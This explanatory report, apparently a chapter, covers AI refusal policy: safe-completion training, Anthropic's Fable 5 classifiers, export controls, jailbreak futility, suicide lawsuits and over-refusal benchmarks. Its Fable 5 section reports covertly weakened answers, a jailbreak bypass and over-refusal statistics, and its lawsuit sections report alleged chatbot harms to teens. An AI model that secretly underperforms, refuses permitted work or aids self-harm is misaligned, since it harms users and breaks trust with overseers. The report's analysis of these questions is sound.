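Both scores run from 0 to 1. Some made-up scores show how this changes what the model learns:

| Reply to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. Borderline answers are harder to discourage. One that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would get 0.63, slightly more than the general answer. The method therefore depends on the automated grader marking down risky details heavily enough.

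The paper's main example involves igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, gave exact figures when the question resembled an engineering exercise but refused when asked for the same figures more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the question was worded as an engineering exercise, and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead. A licensed fireworks technician would have got more from o3, so safe completions can be stricter than the refusals they replace.

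OpenAI also had outside reviewers compare GPT-5's and o3's answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its safety policy. They gave GPT-5 a safety score of 0.90 and o3 0.85. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%, and the rest were ties. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. Those percentages cover only answers judged unsafe, so they measure how severe the failures were, not how often they occurred.

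OpenAI ran these tests itself. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in more than its safety training, so Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method. Reviewers rated them about equally safe (0.90 for safe completions and 0.87 for refusals) but preferred the safe-completion model for helpfulness by 53% to 30%. In the automated tests, that model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe.

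### Anthropic and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic began cutting needless refusals with Claude 3 in 2024, and its OR-Bench scores improved. Refusals of biology queries later increased, as RefusalBench showed for Claude Opus 4.7. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology queries to it.

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but classifiers screen Fable 5's conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

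Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. It said it was blocking more because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. But medical research can look like weapons research. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

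Fable 5 also had a larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic launch. Anthropic said waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. For programmers, getting the model sooner was probably worth the larger margin. Biologists got little from the launch, though they could still use Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers many people who never ask about biology or hacking, so it understates how often the safeguards affect those who do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback but 55.56% when Vals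 AI counted each refusal as a failure.

Researchers were angriest about a restriction that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page technical document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, mocked the limits: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can’t help you." Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible.

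Hiding a restriction has some security value, because a visible block shows an attacker which wording to avoid. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better than refusals, since a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. But a legitimate scientist could also act on a wrong answer, whereas a visible refusal would at least let them seek help from another source. Once users know that a model may give wrong answers deliberately, they also have reason to suspect that its ordinary mistakes are deliberate.

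The restriction also had a commercial side. Anthropic argued that the restriction avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, but the company could still use its best model for its own AI research. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, said this would increase the imbalance of power. His objection applies less to the biology limits, which don't protect Anthropic from competitors in the same way.

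Researchers wanted fewer restrictions, but the US government worried that the existing ones had failed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

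Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By that account, the bypass gave attackers little or no additional capability, though officials could reasonably have worried that it would lead to worse bypasses. Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

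The episode gave Anthropic a strong incentive to block too much. Thousands of unnecessary fallbacks had brought complaints, but one bypass of disputed importance had taken its best model off the market for more than two weeks. A few months earlier, another part of the government had proposed banning discretionary refusals in federal contracts.

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It retrained the classifier after rewriting its rules to spell out harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help more people interpret lab results or study biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

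Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic says, or just blocks fewer requests.

Later changes have varied by subject and user. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards send requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5's did. Fable 5.1, however, kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic has also introduced a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards. Verification helps with dual-use requests because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same words, but it could exclude students and independent researchers who can't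 show an affiliation.

### Are these refusals futile?

Some people reject this whole approach, including jailbreakers such as the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who publicises ways around new models' guardrails, and builders of "uncensored" open-weight models. They argue that adults should be free to seek information, and that software on a person's own computer should follow its owner's wishes rather than a company's values. They also argue that guardrails are futile because determined people get around them while everyone else puts up with the refusals.

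Some evidence supports the practical argument. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But they were answering test questions, and many may never have met a refusal, so this doesn't show that they could have obtained help with a weapon. The Decoder cites a study of terrorist groups jailbreaking commercial chatbots to plan attacks. During brief testing before Fable 5's launch, AISI also made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

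Open-weight models are the harder problem because people can remove their refusals, and the developer can't monitor or block what a model does on someone else's computer. These models are also catching up with the best closed models. In 2025 they trailed by six to ten months on AISI's cybersecurity tests, and AISI has since found a narrower gap, which The Decoder reports is about four months. AISI cautions that the current gap may not predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made from April 2026.

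Defenders of refusals reply that a guardrail can be useful without being unbreakable. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, which is of limited use in a network attack because the attacker has to find a way in, exploit it and then move between machines.

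An attacker also has to get past several defences. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, screens conversations with classifiers, and keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. If three defences each missed 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 1,000 would get past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In practice more would probably get through, because a disguise that gets past one defence may also get past the next.

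Refusals by closed models can still be useful even though open models exist. AISI argues that while the best closed models are ahead, defenders with access to them can prepare before the same abilities become freely available. Refusals then give defenders a few months, which is valuable in cybersecurity if companies use the time to fix their software. The delay may be less useful in biology, where new vaccines and other defences usually take longer to develop.

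The autonomy argument against refusals is strongest for someone who wants to write a violent novel or study security on their own machines. But a general-purpose model without refusals also helps attackers.

Safety advocates warn against loosening these limits before there is enough evidence to judge the risk. Zhang and colleagues want developers to show that their models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or to add much stronger guardrails before wide release. That standard puts the burden of proof on developers, and it hinders honest researchers needlessly when the danger turns out to be small. The case for it is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, could retrain Fable 5's classifier within weeks of a reported bypass.

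## Protecting users from themselves

When a chatbot refuses to advise an adult on extreme fasting, it mainly protects the person asking. Whether the refusal is justified depends largely on whether that person's choice is informed and voluntary. Soft paternalism means stepping in when it isn't, as with a child or someone in crisis. Hard paternalism means overriding a competent adult who understands and accepts the risk.

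John Stuart Mill rejected hard paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), but made an exception for children. He also thought it right to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him serves his own wishes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg added in *Harm to Self* (1986) that a brief intervention can be justified just to find out whether someone is choosing freely.

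The distinction is hard for a chatbot to apply because it may have only one typed sentence to go on, whereas a doctor can see a patient's face and check their age. Unlike the bystander at Mill's bridge, though, a chatbot nearly always has time to give a warning or ask a question, which is a reason to do that first and refuse only if the reply suggests danger. But people can lie about why they are asking, which became an issue in the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide.

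### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. They say it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, though it also repeatedly advised him to seek help. According to Fortune (2025), they claim OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that automatically ended such conversations.

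In its answer to the court, OpenAI said that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had got past the chatbot's warnings by saying he was asking about a fictional character. The case was still pending in December 2026.

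OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that the safeguard worked, while the family can reply that the system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation. Neither side needs to defend hard paternalism, since a 16-year-old in crisis is about as clear a case for soft paternalism as there could be. They disagree about what caused his death and how much more OpenAI should have done.

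Developers face a harder problem when a user says a question about suicide is for a fictional character. Anyone can make that claim, but a model that always rejects it can't help novelists write about suicide. One compromise is for the model to help with the character's feelings and the effect on the family but leave out practical details about the method, which a novel rarely needs.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its guardrails work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates OpenAI's safeguards many messages later. Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench can't detect that failure because they use single prompts. OpenAI said in 2026 that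 it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

### The other lawsuits

Before the Raines' suit, Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide in those cases whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

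A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died in five early wrongful-death cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Rules that cover only minors could not have protected the three adults, so any guardrail that might have helped them would have to apply to adults too.

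State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They allege that ChatGPT has assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that some of its guardrails are easy to get around.

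The San Francisco cases depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families could win by proving that a defect caused harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service. Earlier rulings on social media differ, according to the National Law Review. In 2023 a California court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court examined the disputed features of several platforms one by one. Under the federal court's approach, a weak crisis safeguard might count as a defective product even if ChatGPT as a whole did not.

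Whoever wins, these lawsuits mostly punish developers for too little caution. A family can sue over answers that preceded a death, but someone who gave up after ChatGPT declined a question about their medicine has little basis for a suit. That gives developers a reason to refuse more requests, including those from adults who would not have been harmed by an answer.

### How OpenAI tightened ChatGPT

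In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency in users. The company added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and described its aim in helping with personal problems as "guiding—not deciding".

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Safety classifiers block replies that break these rules, and the protections are stricter for minors and people who aren't logged in. A flat refusal would also withhold the instructions, but it would give someone in distress no support and might end the only conversation they were having about their distress.

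OpenAI also treated danger to the user differently from danger to other people. Under its August 2025 policy, human reviewers could refer an imminent threat against someone else to the police, but the company did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. This resembles Mill's distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others, which is least convincing for children because he didn't extend the same liberty to them.

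More than 170 mental health experts helped with a later update, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The update taught the model to recognise distress more reliably and calm conversations down, and OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. In the company's tests, the share of replies that followed its rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide prompts and from 27% to 92% for psychosis prompts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. About one reply in eleven to the suicide prompts still broke the rules, but the rate in real conversations may differ because test prompts aren't a random sample of what people type.

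In 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier conversations so it could notice a risk that builds up over time. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT more guarded with someone who was never at risk, but users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries.

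As with other safety classifiers, most of the people a distress detector flags will not be at risk. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of users express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. A hypothetical detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 people at risk and 9,985 who were not, so about seven in eight flags would be mistakes. Those mistakes would do little harm if a flag only added a crisis number to a normal answer, but if it ended the conversation, nearly 10,000 people per million would lose help they might have wanted.

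OpenAI's improvements may also miss conversations that contain no obviously dangerous request. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after the 2025 changes. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and romanticised death. He also alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If he is right, a filter for dangerous instructions would have missed much of the problem, because the same discussion of Stoicism could be harmless to another user.

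### Guessing who is a child

OpenAI once specified the same ideal behaviour for every user. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and the following month it described a system to predict whether a user is under 18 and automatically move minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). Prediction spares most adults from showing identification, but it misclassifies some adults as minors and some minors as adults.

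Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and that the system identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors.

| | Minors given the adult version | Adults given the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Stricter setting (catches 95% of minors, misjudges 10% of adults) | 5,000 | 90,000 |

The stricter setting protects 5,000 more teenagers and restricts 45,000 more adults, or nine adults for each teenager. Whether that is worth it depends on what the teen version withholds, because losing frank medical information could do real harm, while losing graphic fiction for a while is an annoyance.

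Mistaking an adult for a teenager is also easier to correct than mistaking a teenager for an adult. An adult given the teen version will probably notice the restrictions and can prove their age, though that means giving up some privacy. A 15-year-old with the adult version has no reason to complain, so the developer may never learn of the mistake.

Soft paternalism justifies treating minors differently, but restrictions can also hurt the teenagers they are meant to protect. A 16-year-old may need a plain answer about contraception or abuse, and parental controls could expose a teenager who is afraid of a parent.

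Some protections are now law. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing social relationships, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has required crisis procedures and regular reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. These laws mostly require referrals and disclosure rather than refusals, so they restrict adults very little.

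### Erotica for adults

On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company had reduced the serious risks and could relax the rules. From December it would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for those who had verified their age.

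Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times that before loosening any restrictions, the company should publish evidence that it had fixed the mental health problems. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, also objected that sexualised chatbots could harm users' mental health. OpenAI missed the December date and postponed the feature.

Refusing to write erotica for a competent adult who wants it is close to pure hard paternalism, provided that it involves no real people. The case for refusal is much weaker than it was for Grok's undressed photographs, which harmed third parties. The better objections are that the user may not be an adult, or may be too dependent on the chatbot to choose freely. Both are soft paternalist arguments, and both depend on evidence about how well OpenAI can identify minors and dependent users. Adler's demand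 for that evidence was therefore reasonable even for people who have no objection to erotica.

### Refusing harmless health questions

Most health questions come from people who are neither children nor in crisis, and refusing to answer can send them to worse sources. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models refuse safe health prompts. They adapted OR-Bench's method, using the open-weight model Kimi K2 to rewrite 2,306 harmful health prompts. They kept the 31,920 rewrites that at least four of seven screening models judged safe, then tested 30 models on them.

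The table shows some of the refusal rates on a hard set of about 1,000 prompts.

| Model | All hard prompts | Self-harm | Unqualified medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 84.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 77.5% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 36.6% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 39.4% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 63.4% | 22.7% |
| Meditron-7B (a medical model) | 6.9% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
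| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the hard set contains only prompts that at least ten of the 30 models had refused, so the differences between models are more informative. Qwen-Max refused almost nothing, and for about 70% of the hard prompts it gave a partial or full answer that was judged safe. But it also refused fewer of the openly harmful prompts than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Meditron-7B rarely refused either, yet under 10% of its answers were both safe and useful, so a low refusal rate doesn't make a model a good source of medical help.

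A bigger problem is that some of the "harmless" prompts don't look harmless. The researchers told Kimi K2 to keep the original intention while avoiding language that might set off a moderation system, and to use metaphor if a prompt was too toxic. Those instructions are much like the ones someone would give to write a jailbreak. One rewritten prompt asks how to reinterpret the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about a mole. Fifteen models refused it, arguably rightly, because it reads like a request to fake medical evidence. Human annotators checked how the researchers had categorised a sample of the original harmful prompts, but not whether the rewrites were harmless.

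The refusal counts may also be too high, because Zhang, Huang and colleagues searched replies for typical refusal phrases, which can appear in sympathetic and useful answers. They found that GPT, Gemini and Claude models had high rates of both refusals and safe, useful answers, which suggests that some replies were counted as both. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that leading models turn away most people with borderline questions, though it is good evidence that developers set very different limits on health questions.

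A lawsuit from October 2026 concerns the opposite error. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, in effect practising medicine without a licence. Someone who believes adults should make their own medical decisions can still object to such an answer if it was wrong or left out the danger, because a person who follows such advice hasn't knowingly accepted the risk. For an adult who wants to stop a medicine, a safe completion could explain why stopping suddenly is dangerous, help them prepare questions for a doctor and leave the doses to someone who knows their history.
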